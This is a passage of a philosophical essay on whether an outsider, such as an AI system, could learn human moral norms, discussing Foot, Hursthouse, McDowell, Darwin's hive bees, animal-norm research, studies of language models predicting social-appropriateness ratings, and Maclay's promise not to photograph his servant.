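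Foot could reply that this person still needs language, which a sign language provides, so the mistake was only to describe the need too narrowly. That seems right about the larynx, but it makes the observer's job harder. People are good at finding ways around specific needs, so a need they can't get around has to be very general. But an observer can't work out much about what someone should do in a particular situation from a need as general as the need for language or for trust.

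### Darwin's hive

More than a century before McDowell, Darwin also imagined what would happen if social animals became intelligent. In *The Descent of Man*, he expected them to acquire a conscience. Social instincts are always present, he argued, whereas a desire such as hunger passes and leaves only a faint memory. An animal that had eaten when it could have helped a companion would later look back and feel dissatisfied with itself, because its hunger would be gone but its attachment to the companion would remain. Once such animals had language, the community's opinion would guide them too, and habit would strengthen the effect.

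Darwin didn't think that every social animal with human-level intelligence would acquire a conscience like ours. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers". Mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

An outsider studying these people would see women killing their brothers, hear everybody praise them for it and learn that a woman who had spared her brother felt guilty. This would be excellent evidence of a social norm, but the outsider still wouldn't know whether the women had good reason to kill their brothers. Darwin attributes their feeling that they ought to do it to a stronger or more enduring instinct. A woman who reasoned like McDowell's wolf could have that feeling and still ask whether she should act on it.

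The philosopher Henry Sidgwick raised something like this objection when he remarked that "a superior bee" would surely look for a milder solution to the problem of population. Darwin claimed in a note that many of the peoples he called savages dealt with the problem by methods that included killing baby girls, so he doubted that the bee's solution would be any milder. This is a fair reply if the question is what a clever bee would probably do, but not if it is what the bee would have reason to do. Darwin would then be inferring what a rational creature should do from what people have done, and Hursthouse rejects that inference.

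Another critic, Frances Power Cobbe, objected that the example reversed the principles of social duty. Darwin replied that she had overlooked the fact that bees acquired their instincts for the good of the community. His reply fits quite well with how Foot judges real bees. If a colony does better when its workers kill the drones, a worker that spares them may well be defective. Darwin stipulates that the people in his example never think to ask whether there is another way to keep everyone fed. But they could ask, and if there was another way, they wouldn't need to kill anybody.

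### Foot's answer

Foot agreed that reason makes human beings very different from other animals, but she denied that it calls for a different kind of evaluation. In her interview with Voorhoeve, she said that the step from animals to human beings is like the step from plants to animals. Each step brings new abilities and new needs, and therefore new ways of being defective. She thought animals that liked alcohol and had enough of it would probably drink themselves to death. People can understand what alcohol does to them and control the urge to drink, so unlike other animals, they can have the virtue of temperance.

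On this view, we morally judge a human being's will. Foot described virtues as "intelligent dispositions to take certain things as reasons for action", and vices as defects of the will. A just person treats "I promised her" and "It belongs to him" as reasons. The reasoning is the same as for the wolf that never hunts. Human beings live by relying on one another's word, so a human being needs to treat a promise as a reason to act, and one who never does is defective.

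Foot thought that someone who fails to look after himself has a defect of the will just as much as someone who is unjust, and she disliked the word "moral" because its usual sense separates the two.

Foot still had to explain why everyone has reason to be just. Many philosophers had started with a theory of rationality, for example that it is rational to get as much of what you want as possible, and then tried to show that justice was rational by that standard. Foot thought none had succeeded. Her friend Warren Quinn suggested a different approach by asking why anyone should value being rational if a despicable act could count as rational. Foot took this to mean that a theory of rationality has to pass the test of morality, instead of the other way round.

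Foot defended this to Voorhoeve with the example of a young smoker who says he doesn't care about the chance of getting lung cancer in twenty years. Voorhoeve was inclined to say that the smoker fails to recognise something he should. When Foot asked where that "should" came from, he suggested that it would be normal to care, but he soon dropped the idea because an uncommon attitude can be rational. Foot's explanation was that people need prudence to live well. They need justice and charity too, so anyone who calls the smoker silly will find it hard to explain why an unjust person isn't also making a mistake.

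In another example, quoted in the *Philosophers' Magazine* article *Philippa Foot*, she says that our way of life depends on a stranger who finds us asleep not thinking it all right to kill us or to take the tools we need for the next day's work. According to the article, her point was that an action isn't rational if it expresses a disposition that undermines our ability to live together well, however many of our desires it satisfies.

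I doubt that this would satisfy anyone who asked the wolf's question in earnest. 

 

A man about to take the traveller's tools could agree that human life depends on people leaving such tools alone, and still ask why he should leave them. Foot answers that recognising such reasons is part of being rational, so he is asking why he should do what is rational, and no further reason can be given for that. Her position is consistent, but it gives him no new motive, and she seems to have accepted this. When Voorhoeve brought up a coolly calculating man who cares nothing for morality, she granted that "irrational" might not be quite the right word for him, but insisted that he was defective because he failed to recognise and act on a reason.

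Hendley argues that McDowell's objections don't justify rejecting Foot's view, and only clarify how much of it we can defend. He also thinks McDowell needs something like Foot's view to support his own belief that ethical reasons are real. On a modest version of Foot's view, facts about human needs would explain why a promise is a reason, even if they can't persuade somebody who ignores promises. That would be enough for an outsider, which wants to know what people have reason to do and doesn't have to persuade anyone. But the outsider would have to find out which dispositions of the will human life depends on, and it can't observe a person's will directly, as it can a wolf's teeth.

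### Two conclusions that are easy to confuse

Suppose that the objection is completely successful, and that no record of human behaviour, however long, shows how human beings should live. It would be natural to conclude that an outsider could never find out. But the objection supports only the first of these two claims:

- Human behaviour is not sufficient evidence of human norms.
- No outsider could know human norms.

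The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a record of behaviour isn't enough to reveal a wolf's ends either, yet nobody thinks that only a wolf could know when a wolf is defective. Naturalists also rely on assumptions about what wolves need and on examining the animal itself. Behaviour may be a poorer guide to human norms than to a wolf's, but then an observer of human beings just has to rely more on other sources.

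People need those other sources too. A child who only watched adults would see them keep some promises and break others. Adults also tell the child which of these actions were wrong and why. To show that no outsider could know human norms, one would also have to show that only humans have access to whatever makes up for the shortcomings of behaviour as evidence. This isn't obviously true, since an outsider who could understand people's stated reasons, for example, could learn from them too.

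McDowell's account of moral knowledge might seem to supply the premise. According to *An Unrealistic Account of Moral Reasons* (Cadilha, 2019), McDowell thinks that moral reasons exist whether or not anyone notices them, but that people need the right upbringing to see them. If you find a wallet that a passer-by has dropped, you have a reason to give it back. Someone with a bad upbringing may not see this reason, and he might need something like a conversion to see it, because he can't reach it by reasoning from what he already cares about. A list of correct answers couldn't replace a good upbringing, which enables people to recognise reasons in situations that are new to them.

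Cadilha objects that this makes moral knowledge largely a matter of luck, and that McDowell offers no independent way to check who is seeing correctly. Even if he can answer her, his view separates people with a good upbringing from everyone else, including many humans. It would exclude every outsider only if nothing an outsider could experience would have the same effect as a good upbringing, and his view leaves that question open.

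Martha Nussbaum comes closer to saying that only members of our species could know its norms. In a passage that Clewell quotes, she writes that human nature "just is an inside perspective, not a thing at all", meaning that it consists of the most basic and widely shared experiences of human beings who live and reason together. An outsider presumably wouldn't have had these experiences. But historians know a good deal about battles they never fought in, because people who fought in them left accounts. To exclude the outsider, one would have to argue that no account of human life could convey enough of what it is like, and Nussbaum's remark doesn't establish this by itself.

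Hursthouse agrees with McDowell that we can test an ethical belief only against our other ethical beliefs. She compares this to repairing a ship at sea, where the sailors can replace any plank but must stand on the others while they do it. She thinks even history is no neutral test of whether human beings can flourish, because we read history in light of what we already believe. If she is right, an outsider with no ethical beliefs to work from would have nowhere to begin. But it might learn a set of human ethical beliefs and then examine how well they fit together, as a scholar does with the ethics of a vanished society. To rule this out, one would have to show that only somebody who lives by such beliefs can judge how well they fit together.

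Thompson compares moral knowledge to people's knowledge of their own intentional actions. If you are making tea, you know it without watching your hands, and he suggests that human beings might know some of their own norms from the inside in a similar way. But your sister in the doorway also knows, by looking, that you are making tea. Thompson could reply that human beings help to make a promise a reason by treating it as one, while an outsider only observes them doing so. But your sister knows what you are doing even though she plays no part in making the tea.

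## Recording a species that gives reasons

Your sister can ask what you are doing instead of working it out just by looking, and you might tell her that a friend is coming round. Your answer is also something she observes, and if she doubts it, she can wait to see whether the friend turns up.

An outsider could study human beings in the same way. People argue about what to do, make excuses, blame each other, teach their children and write books about all of this. Unlike wolves, they leave a record of what they think they ought to do, and anyone who understands the language can follow it. The outsider's best answer to the objection about rational animals is therefore that talking is also a kind of behaviour.

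How much an observer learns from this depends on how closely it can look. In *On Aggression* (1963), the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz imagined an observer on another planet whose telescope was too weak to show individual people, so it saw only large events such as wars and the migrations of whole peoples. Lorenz thought this observer would never guess that intelligence, let alone moral responsibility, governed human behaviour. But from that distance the observer also couldn't learn that many of the soldiers had argued about whether they should be there.

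The observer who toured the world in 1700 and found slavery nearly everywhere could have learned more by listening and reading. In 1688 four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery and sent it to their fellow Quakers. They appealed to the rule that we should treat others as we want them to treat us. By reading the protest, the observer would have learned that some people already condemned slavery, and why. But the observer would also have heard slave-owners defend slavery, and the Quaker meetings that received the protest declined to act on it. The observer would have learned the arguments on both sides, but not which were good.

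It helps to separate four things an observer might write down. Suppose a man goes to the front of a queue in a chemist's shop:

1. What people do: he walks past nine customers and stands at the counter.
2. What people enforce: two customers protest, and the chemist tells him to wait.
3. What people offer as a reason: he says his daughter is having an asthma attack, and someone replies that everybody there is ill.
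4. What is a good reason: an asthma attack justifies jumping the queue, but being in a hurry to get home doesn't.

A camera with a microphone would capture everything in the first three entries, but not the fact that an asthma attack is a good reason. Hursthouse's "rational way", which is any way of living that we can rightly see as good, depends on facts about which reasons are good.

### Norms that nobody can state

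Researchers who study animals have to look for enforcement without help from language, because a chimpanzee can't tell them the rule. Many definitions of a social norm refer to what people believe others expect of them. Under such a definition, a researcher would have to know what an ape believed before she could find a norm in its group.

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Evan Westra have worked with several colleagues on a way around this. They start with what they call a normative regularity, a pattern of conformity that members of a community maintain by how they treat each other. They took the idea from research on animal culture, where scientists had already replaced psychological definitions with ones easier to test.

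To find a normative regularity, a researcher has to show that members of a group behave alike in some respect and that they keep the pattern going among themselves. Similar behaviour isn't enough, since all the monkeys in a forest may eat the same fruit because there is no other. The animals might maintain a pattern by attacking one that departs from it, rewarding one that follows it, or making peace with an offender afterwards. They can do all this without knowing that there is a rule.

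The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has a similar account. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* (Monsó and Moore, 2023) divides it into compliance, enforcement and commentary. Compliance means acting in ways that win approval and avoid disapproval. Enforcement means responding favourably to behaviour one likes and unfavourably to behaviour one dislikes. Commentary means judging in words what is appropriate. Monsó and Moore asked Heyes whether animals that can't comment could have norms. She answered in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* that they could, because compliance and enforcement are enough for an implicit norm.

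Vervet monkeys that join a new group might take up its food preferences. Heyes would count this as evidence of a norm if the newcomers changed *because* the residents rewarded the usual way of feeding or punished other ways. The residents needn't realise that their preference is typical of the group, or intend to teach it.

The newcomers might instead just copy what they see. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could check whether a newcomer changes its diet after a resident reacts to it, and whether it goes back to its old food when no resident is near.

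Researchers have found little evidence of this kind so far. *The emergence of human prosociality*, a 2014 review, found no evidence that primates had anything resembling norms. In the one experiment on the question, dominant chimpanzees collapsed a thief's food table if the thief had taken their own food, but did nothing if it had taken another chimpanzee's, even a relative's. In *Human and nonhuman norms* (2024), Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra still called the evidence only suggestive, though they argued that humans share many of the mechanisms behind their norms with other animals. The two papers differ in tone partly because the review required norms to be binding and general, a much stricter standard than a pattern that a group maintains.

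This method would suit an outsider studying people, because it works even when people can't state a rule or state it falsely. Few of us could say how far to stand from a stranger in a lift, but we edge away from someone who stands too close. A manager may say that everyone is free to speak in meetings and then cut off the junior staff whenever they do. An outsider who watched how the rule is enforced would learn, as the junior staff have, that they are expected to keep quiet.

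Enforcement often leaves the rule unclear. If a village scolds a boy for taking a woman's fish, the rule could forbid taking any fish, taking that woman's fish, or being seen to take one. More scoldings would rule out some of these, but a rule against being seen is much harder to rule out, because people scold only the boys they catch.

Knowing a norm is also different from knowing what will happen to someone who breaks it. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, point out that earlier efforts to align AI systems mostly taught them which acts people accept. Social intelligence also requires some idea of who will enforce a norm and how, whether by public shaming, prison or something in between. They call these expectations metanorms. An outsider that learned about metanorms only from text might expect too much punishment, if people write about quarrels more often than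 about violations they let pass.

### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can predict what people will say about situations the models have never experienced, such as standing in a queue or sitting through a job interview.

The researchers combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, belching and reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. They had ratings from 555 Americans (coincidentally the same number), each of whom had judged 50 scenarios on a scale from 0, extremely inappropriate, to 9, extremely appropriate. They then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that has since been retired, to estimate the average American rating of each scenario. They asked five times and averaged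 the answers.

GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the average ratings. They were off by 0.68 points on average, and none of the 555 participants came that close to the average ratings. Participants could answer only in whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the model's estimates, which were still closer than the answers of 553 participants. The researchers repeated the test with three newer models. With rounded estimates, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7 per cent of participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96 per cent.

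The participants gave their own ratings, whereas the models had to estimate the group's average, so the comparison doesn't show that these models know American norms better than Americans do. Suppose 100 people judge singing on a bus, and half rate it 3 and half rate it 7. The average is 5. A model that answers 5 has made no error, while every person is off by two points, even if they all know exactly how opinion is divided.

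Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but think the comparison is still fair, because someone who rates an act as appropriate is mostly reporting what she thinks the shared standard is. That is probably true of belching at a job interview but less plausible for praying aloud in a park, which some people would rate highly on principle while knowing that others disapprove. The researchers suggest addressing this by asking people to predict the average too.

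The models also tended to overrate and underrate the same scenarios, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60. All four rated mumbling at the movies below 2, but people gave it an average of 4. Three of the four badly underrated reading in church, while GPT-5 overrated it. All four overrated kissing at the movies.

Strimling and colleagues offer explanations that they admit are speculative. "Mumble" usually sounds like a criticism, but mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. People who imagined someone reading in church probably thought of hymns and prayers. If this is right, the models were wrong about what people would be doing in these scenarios rather than about what Americans approve of. The error about kissing may be of a different sort, since couples in films and novels kiss at the movies without annoying the people around them.

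Haggstrom (2025) points out in *LLM knowledge of social norms* that doing well on this test means coming close to the average human judgement. The test doesn't measure whether that judgement is right. If Americans are too hard on people who mumble at the movies, a model would score better for being equally hard on them. A system tested in the same way on slave-owners in 1700 would have scored highly for predicting that they found slavery appropriate.

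### From one country to ninety

The study covered only the United States, but three of its researchers have since published a wider test, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026). It used survey answers from 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey, first described in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, covered 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park. The researchers asked four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) to estimate the average rating in each society.

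The models were good at estimating which acts people in a given society found more appropriate than other acts. Their estimates correlated with people's ratings at 0.83 to 0.87 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match. They were poor at estimating which societies found a given act more appropriate, with an average correlation of only 0.23 to 0.33. They also estimated the differences between societies at less than half the size the survey had measured.

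The models also did not consistently outperform individual people. Averaged over the 90 societies, a model's estimates were closer to a society's average than 46 to 82 per cent of its respondents were, depending on the model. In some societies, a model outperformed almost none of the respondents. The earlier result, in which models outperformed nearly every participant, may therefore depend a good deal on the participants being American, though the two surveys also differed in other ways.

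Asking in the local language helped a little, but no model reproduced the differences the survey found between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether asked in English or Arabic.

When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave estimates closest to those they gave for the United States. The fourth model's estimates were closest to those it gave for Australia, with the United States second. An outsider trying to describe human beings in general may likewise describe the people it has read most about, as zoologists did when they took the wolves of Basel for wolves in general. It may also describe those people incorrectly. When the researchers ranked all 90 societies by how closely their actual ratings matched the estimates a model gave with no society named, the United States came between 4th and 24th.

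The researchers also compared the new survey with one from about twenty years earlier, and asked the models to estimate how ratings had changed. Guessing that every act had become more acceptable would have given the right direction for 56 per cent of the scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right for 65 per cent, but the other three were right for only 46 to 52 per cent. These models could describe a society's current norms fairly well but could not tell which way those norms had moved. An outsider would need to do better than this to learn what human beings are able to change.

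The survey did not use representative samples, and on average 70 per cent of a society's respondents were students. Eriksson and colleagues checked whether this reliance on students accounted for the poor results, and found that asking GPT-5 specifically about students made hardly any difference.

### From ratings to reasons

A rating shows that someone disapproves but not why. For some scenarios, the survey in 90 societies also asked what a person who disapproved would see as the main problem. Respondents could answer that the act was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense, that the problem was something else, or that they couldn't imagine anyone disapproving.

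These answers helped to explain the models' errors. The models were better at judging differences between societies when the behaviour was one that critics would call vulgar. GPT-5's estimates correlated with people's ratings across societies at 0.62 for kissing and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences involving vulgarity, so the models have more to learn from. They call this provisional because the survey covered only 15 behaviours. If they are right, an outsider that learns from human writing will know less about the norms people take for granted than about those they argue over.

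Excuses are a better source of reasons than survey answers, because people give them unasked and have something at stake. Someone who says he is late because the train broke down is admitting that lateness needs an excuse, and showing what he expects people to accept as one. An observer who collected enough excuses could discover a norm even if people broke it every day, and would also learn that people accept a broken-down train as an excuse but not a good television programme.

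Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that the evaluations mainly check whether a model agrees with human judgements about carefully chosen scenarios. The scenarios often come with the relevant facts already picked out. In ordinary life, people have to pick out those facts themselves and may not even notice that there is an ethical question to answer.

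### The photograph Maclay did not take

Foot gives an example in which an observer would have had almost nothing to notice. Nicholas Miklouho-Maclay, a Russian anthropologist, worked in South-East Asia and the Pacific in the nineteenth century. A man from the Malay Archipelago entered his service on condition that Maclay never photograph him. One day, while the man was asleep, Maclay was badly tempted to take his picture, since he was collecting this sort of material and the man would never have known. But he remembered the agreement and took no photograph.

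A record of what people do would not show that Maclay kept his promise that afternoon, because he took no photograph of his servant on any other day either. Even if he had taken one, an observer who hadn't understood the agreement would have seen only a man using a camera. An outsider studying promises needs language from the start, because you can't count kept and broken promises without knowing what people said to each other.

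No one enforced the promise that afternoon either. But the outsider could find plenty of enforcement elsewhere, since people who break promises lose friends and customers, and courts sometimes make them pay. Andrews and Westra's method would easily show that human groups maintain promise-keeping. The difficulty is the same as with the boy and the fish. People punish only the breaches they discover, so every punishment fits both the rule "Keep your promises" and the rule "Don't let anyone find out that you broke a promise". Maclay could have taken the photograph without breaking the second rule.

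The reasons people give help an outsider tell these two rules apart. We know about Maclay's temptation only because he told people, and Foot found the story in the memoirs of the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin. The reason Maclay gave was that he had agreed not to. People generally talk about promises this way. Parents don't teach their children to keep promises unless they can get away with breaking them. Someone who learns that a friend broke a promise years ago may be angry, and hearing "You weren't supposed to find out" makes it worse. An outsider that followed these conversations could be confident that the norm people profess covers secret breaches too, whatever people do when nobody is watching.

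Gorevan (2009), in *Philippa Foot's 'Natural Goodness'*, notes that Foot's just person treats a promise as a reason and gives it a certain weight. The outsider can often tell from what people say and give up how much weight a promise carries for them, but it still has to find out whether they are right.

Anscombe approached that question by asking what people need promises for. People constantly need each other to do things and have few ways to make that happen. You can push a man over, but you can't usefully get him to write a letter by pushing his hand. You can give him orders if you have authority over him, threaten him if you are stronger, or rely on his affection if he loves you. But most people have no such hold over most of the people whose help they need. A promise gives them one by letting people, as Foot put it to Voorhoeve, "bind one another's will".

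An Aristotelian necessity is something without which people can't have or achieve some good. According to Vogler's *Aristotelian Necessity* (2020), Anscombe introduced this way of thinking about ethics and Foot named it. Foot thought we could argue for rights in the same way, by looking at how much depends on them. The rule against taking a sleeping traveller's tools passes this test, but nobody would take seriously a claim to a right not to be annoyed, because not being annoyed isn't important enough.

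An outsider could learn much of this. It could study what people do where promises are worth little, and would probably find them demanding payment in advance or dealing only with relatives. It could also work out why a promise has to cover secret breaches. Maclay's servant couldn't watch the camera while he slept, so a promise that held only while he was awake would have been almost useless to him. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, 4.4.3, “The Good Promise-Keeper”* reports that Foot, commenting on the case, called a promise a special tool that people invented to conduct their lives better. It creates an obligation that isn't absolute, but that doesn't disappear just because breaking it would be harmless.

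The outsider has learned that human beings need promises, and need them to hold when nobody is looking. This alone doesn't show that Maclay had a good reason to forgo his photograph, since one secret photograph would have left everyone's trust in promises intact. Foot would reply that a man who keeps only the promises he might be caught breaking lacks a disposition that human beings need, and has a defective will. An outsider could understand this reply and still have to decide whether a disposition that people in general need gives each person a reason on each occasion, which is much the same question McDowell's wolf asked about hunting.

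Maclay's reason for refraining was that he had promised, not that human life depends on promises. That general need may explain why a promise counts as a reason, but a person who checked each time whether a particular promise served the need would not be treating the promise itself as binding.

According to Gorevan, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre agreed that many of the virtues Foot discusses are good, but thought she hadn't proved that they are *naturally* good, and he gave promising as an example. He suggested that calling something good should mean that it gives some class of agents a reason to act. On this view, human beings by nature give and assess reasons, so a person who acts against reason exhibits "defective humanity". This ties the defect to human nature much more directly than Foot does. But it also means that an outsider couldn't identify the defect just by studying how people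 live, because it would also have to work out what they have reason to do.

The outsider would struggle to avoid judging reasons for itself, even if it recorded only which reasons people regard as good. Court rulings and books by Foot and MacIntyre would give it plenty of material, but they only add to the reasons people have offered. If the outsider goes by the majority, it will side with the Quaker meetings of 1688 against the four men from Germantown. If it goes by the wisest people instead, it has to decide who they are, and it can hardly do that without judging some of their reasons.

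An outsider can get quite far before it reaches that point. Many reasons depend on factual claims, which it can check as well as anyone. It can also test whether people apply a reason consistently. The men from Germantown did something like this when they asked other Christians to apply a rule they already accepted. An observer in 1700 could have noticed that slave-owners would have objected strongly to being enslaved, and that many of their claims about the people they enslaved were false. This is strong evidence against their defence of slavery. But the observer would still have had to see that it is a fault in a defence if the person making it would never accept it in the other person's position.

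Checking the facts can also mislead. Kropotkin says that people in the archipelago believed a photograph took something out of the person in it. An outsider could establish that photographs do no such thing and conclude that the servant's condition rested on a mistake. But Maclay would still be bound, because he had promised the man not to photograph him, and the promise did not depend on whether the man's belief was true. Given that belief, the servant would also not have accepted Maclay's description of the breach as "harmless".

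Foot accepts that the obligation isn't absolute, so there must be circumstances in which Maclay should have taken the photograph. Suppose the man had been unconscious with a fever and a rash, and a doctor three days away by boat could have recognised the rash from a picture. Some people would say that Maclay should take the photograph and explain himself later, while others would say that the man had made his one condition clear and Maclay had no right to decide it didn't apply. A language model could probably estimate how Americans would rate either choice on a scale from 0 to 9. That would teach Maclay something about Americans, but he would still have to decide whether the fever was a good enough reason to break his word.

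## Applying the four ends to human beings

Maclay could weigh a fever against his promise because he already had some idea of what promises and lives are worth. An outsider without such an idea might try a shortcut, setting aside what people do and say and testing human traits directly against the four ends on Hursthouse's list: the individual's survival, the continuance of the species, characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the group. The naturalist used the same test to judge the wolf that hung back from 20 hunts.

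The shortcut is attractive because so much of the work looks factual. Researchers can find out whether honest people live longer, or whether children do better where neighbours trust each other, and an AI system could read everything they publish. If the four ends are the right ones for human beings, we could identify the virtues mostly by finding out what each trait leads to.

### What Hursthouse keeps and what she changes

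Human beings are social animals, so Hursthouse judges them by the same four ends as wolves. Settegast explains that Hursthouse adds acting for reasons to the aspects she evaluates, but denies that reason gives humans a fifth end, such as a life of contemplation or preparing the soul for an afterlife.

The outsider's task is much easier because preparing the soul is not one of the ends. If it were, nobody could judge a trait without first finding out whether there is an afterlife and what gets people into it. According to *A summary of Chapter 11 Objectivity*, a reader's notes on the last chapter of *On Virtue Ethics*, there is nothing more to say once an ethical disagreement turns out to rest on religious metaphysics.

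But two of the four ends are hard to measure in people. One is characteristic enjoyment, which Hursthouse, as quoted by Copp and Sobel, limits in humans to enjoyments that "we can rightly see as good". A man's enjoyment of tormenting his neighbours doesn't count, however common the taste may be. So an outsider can't apply this end by measuring pleasure, because it has to know already which pleasures are good. The good functioning of the group has the same problem, since a group functions well partly by letting its members have their characteristic enjoyments. A demographer could measure only the other two ends, survival and the continuance of the species.

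When she turns from other animals to human beings, Hursthouse also stops judging the body and its processes, because reasoning and choice don't shape them. A woman with a bad hip may be as good a human being as anyone, though the same hip would make a wolf defective. Hursthouse instead judges what people do for reasons, what they feel and want, and what they do on impulse, if the impulse comes from feelings that upbringing could have shaped.

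Settegast mentions the philosopher Christoph Halbig's objection that Hursthouse breaks the continuity with other living things by leaving out health, and so endangers her naturalism. Settegast replies that the evaluation of animals already differs from that of plants, and that Hursthouse claims only a family resemblance between such evaluations. The reply is reasonable, but the move to human beings is a new kind of change because it removes some of the things to be judged. The move from plants to animals only added to them.

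The test also applies only to character traits. In her 2002 reply to the philosopher Brad Hooker, Hursthouse uses this limit to answer the worry that counting the continuance of the species as an end makes homosexuality a vice. She says homosexuality isn't a character trait, so it can't be a virtue or a vice. A critic could reply that she also evaluates desires, and that sexual orientation is largely a matter of desire. The wording of her test gives her a better answer, because it requires only that a trait not be inimical to the ends. Gay people have always been part of human societies, and the species has not run short of children.

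### Benevolence towards every species alike

Hursthouse tries the test on a trait that some people consider the highest virtue. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that equal suffering matters equally, whichever species the sufferer belongs to. *is impersonal benevolence a virtue*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Hursthouse's doubts about whether "completely impersonal benevolence" of the kind Singer might have in mind is a virtue. She thinks it would probably serve the continuance of the species and the good functioning of the group badly. One way to fill in the reasoning is this:

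1. A virtue has to foster the four ends, or at least not damage them. (Evaluative, since this is the standard.)
2. Someone with impartial benevolence cares no more about human beings than about other animals, and no more about her own children than about anyone else's. (A definition.)
3. Human children need many years of care, and groups hold together largely through people's special attachments to each other. (Factual.)
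4. People with impartial benevolence would give less of this care and form fewer of these attachments. (Factual, but a prediction about people whom hardly anyone has met.)
5. So impartial benevolence would damage the continuance of the species and the good functioning of the group. (Mostly factual, although "good functioning" includes a judgement about which enjoyments are good.)
6. So it isn't a virtue. (Evaluative, and it follows from 1 and 5.)

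The prediction in step 4 is open to doubt. An impartially benevolent mother might look after her own child because she notices that she is the person best placed to do it. Researchers could in principle study whether she would do it as well, through years of broken nights, as a mother who loved her own child most, but they would have little evidence. Many Israeli kibbutzim had children sleep in communal houses for decades, until parents pressed to have them at home. But those parents presumably loved their own children more than other people's all along, so their example doesn't show how impartial parents would behave.

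The result also depends on how many people have the trait. In a town of 10,000, twenty impartially benevolent people might run the animal shelter and send most of their money abroad, and the town's children would be no worse off. If all 10,000 were like that, the children might suffer. Similarly, free riding in wolves works only while most of the pack hunts, and that dependence counted against the free-riding wolf. "Free rider" is an odd description of the twenty, since they are giving things away, though one could say that they too rely on their neighbours to raise the next generation.

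Even an outsider that knew all these facts would need to know how strict the standard is. According to Copp and Sobel, Hursthouse suggests that impartial benevolence would at least serve the ends less well than our current norms of benevolence do. But a trait could do that without damaging the ends. More research would not tell the outsider whether a trait must serve the ends as well as current norms do or only avoid damaging them.

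Someone who shares Singer's view will already object to step 1. The ends are all human ones, so whatever impartial benevolence does for hens and pigs doesn't count. The conclusion that the trait does little good therefore rests on a test that excludes most of the good the trait is supposed to do.

Copp and Sobel press this objection by imagining nonhuman creatures "every bit as rational and nice as us" whose exploitation would make human life go better. They argue that Hursthouse seems committed to calling us morally defective if we failed to exploit them fully. An AI system using the test to learn human morality could itself be one of these creatures.

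Hursthouse's 2002 paper offers a partial reply. She says that courage may require someone to die for an animal or an alien, and that compassion may well require vegetarianism. On this account, the test picks out traits such as courage and compassion, and a person who has them responds to anyone in danger or pain, whatever their species. This reply handles individual acts better than traits. Copp and Sobel could ask about a settled character that is warm towards human beings and ruthless towards clever nonhumans. Hursthouse might doubt that anyone could sustain both attitudes for long, though some slave-owners were affectionate towards their own children.

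### Why the ends should bind anyone

Suppose the factual steps are all correct and impartial benevolence would damage the ends. Copp and Sobel ask whether it follows that we have no good moral reason to adopt it.

If Hursthouse says that impartial benevolence isn't good because it fails the test, then facts about what keeps a social species going settle how we ought to live. But she says that although nature determines how other animals should be, we no longer accept that it could determine how we should be. If she says instead that impartial benevolence might be good even though it fails the test, then the test plays no part in deciding what is good. She would be telling us only to live in ways that we can rightly see as good, which Copp and Sobel say is not a theory.

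Copp and Sobel add that the list seems to lose its support when Hursthouse applies it to people. She drew it up by generalizing about creatures whose nature determines how they should be. If human beings aren't such creatures, she needs a new argument for judging them by the list, and Copp and Sobel find none in her book.

Hursthouse wants a position in between. She claims that the ends "constrain, substantially, what I can reasonably maintain is a virtue", and a constraint can rule out some traits while leaving many others open. But she thinks impartial benevolence may be among those ruled out, and Copp and Sobel can still ask why the ends should rule out any trait at all.

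The outsider's shortcut depends on whether the four ends bind human beings. If they do, the outsider could reach a verdict on each trait from the list of ends and enough facts. Otherwise, even an outsider who carried out the test perfectly would learn only which traits keep human groups going.

Hlobil and Nieswandt, in *Foot without Achilles’ Heel*, express the critics' worry about authority this way: "All these land mines are defective, and this is how they should be." A land mine that doesn't explode fails by the standard for land mines, but anyone who walks across the field is better off for it. Similarly, an admirer of Singer could accept that she is a defective human being by Hursthouse's test and think that this is how she should be.

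Hlobil and Nieswandt believe the objection doesn't apply to Foot, because she never argues that we ought to be good human beings and should therefore be just. They say her critics confuse a reason for acting with the explanation of why it is a reason, which were also different in Maclay's case. On Foot's account, facts about human life belong in the explanation. If someone helped you get a job, that is reason enough to thank her, and you needn't know what makes it a reason, just as a student can draw a valid inference without being able to say why it is valid.

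We use our practical reason to judge land mines, and conclude that it would be better if they didn't work. But on Foot's view, the human life form sets the standard for human practical reason itself, so we have no other standard of reasoning with which to overrule it. Hlobil and Nieswandt say that anyone who demands such a standard is assuming that one exists, which Foot denies.

But that reply is addressed to human beings. An outsider that reasoned by some other standard could see human reasoning much as we see land mines. It might find that human beings have good reason, by the human standard, to be grateful, and still conclude that the world would be better if they were not grateful. It could conclude this without being wrong about what human norms are.

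### Rescuing strangers

Hlobil and Nieswandt defend Foot, who has no list of four ends. Whether their defence also works for Hursthouse depends on what her list is for, and philosophers have interpreted it in very different ways.

The people of an imaginary island are honest, brave and generous with each other. They live long, raise healthy children and enjoy their lives. When a ship breaks up on their reef, they watch the sailors drown and feel nothing. Is their indifference a vice?

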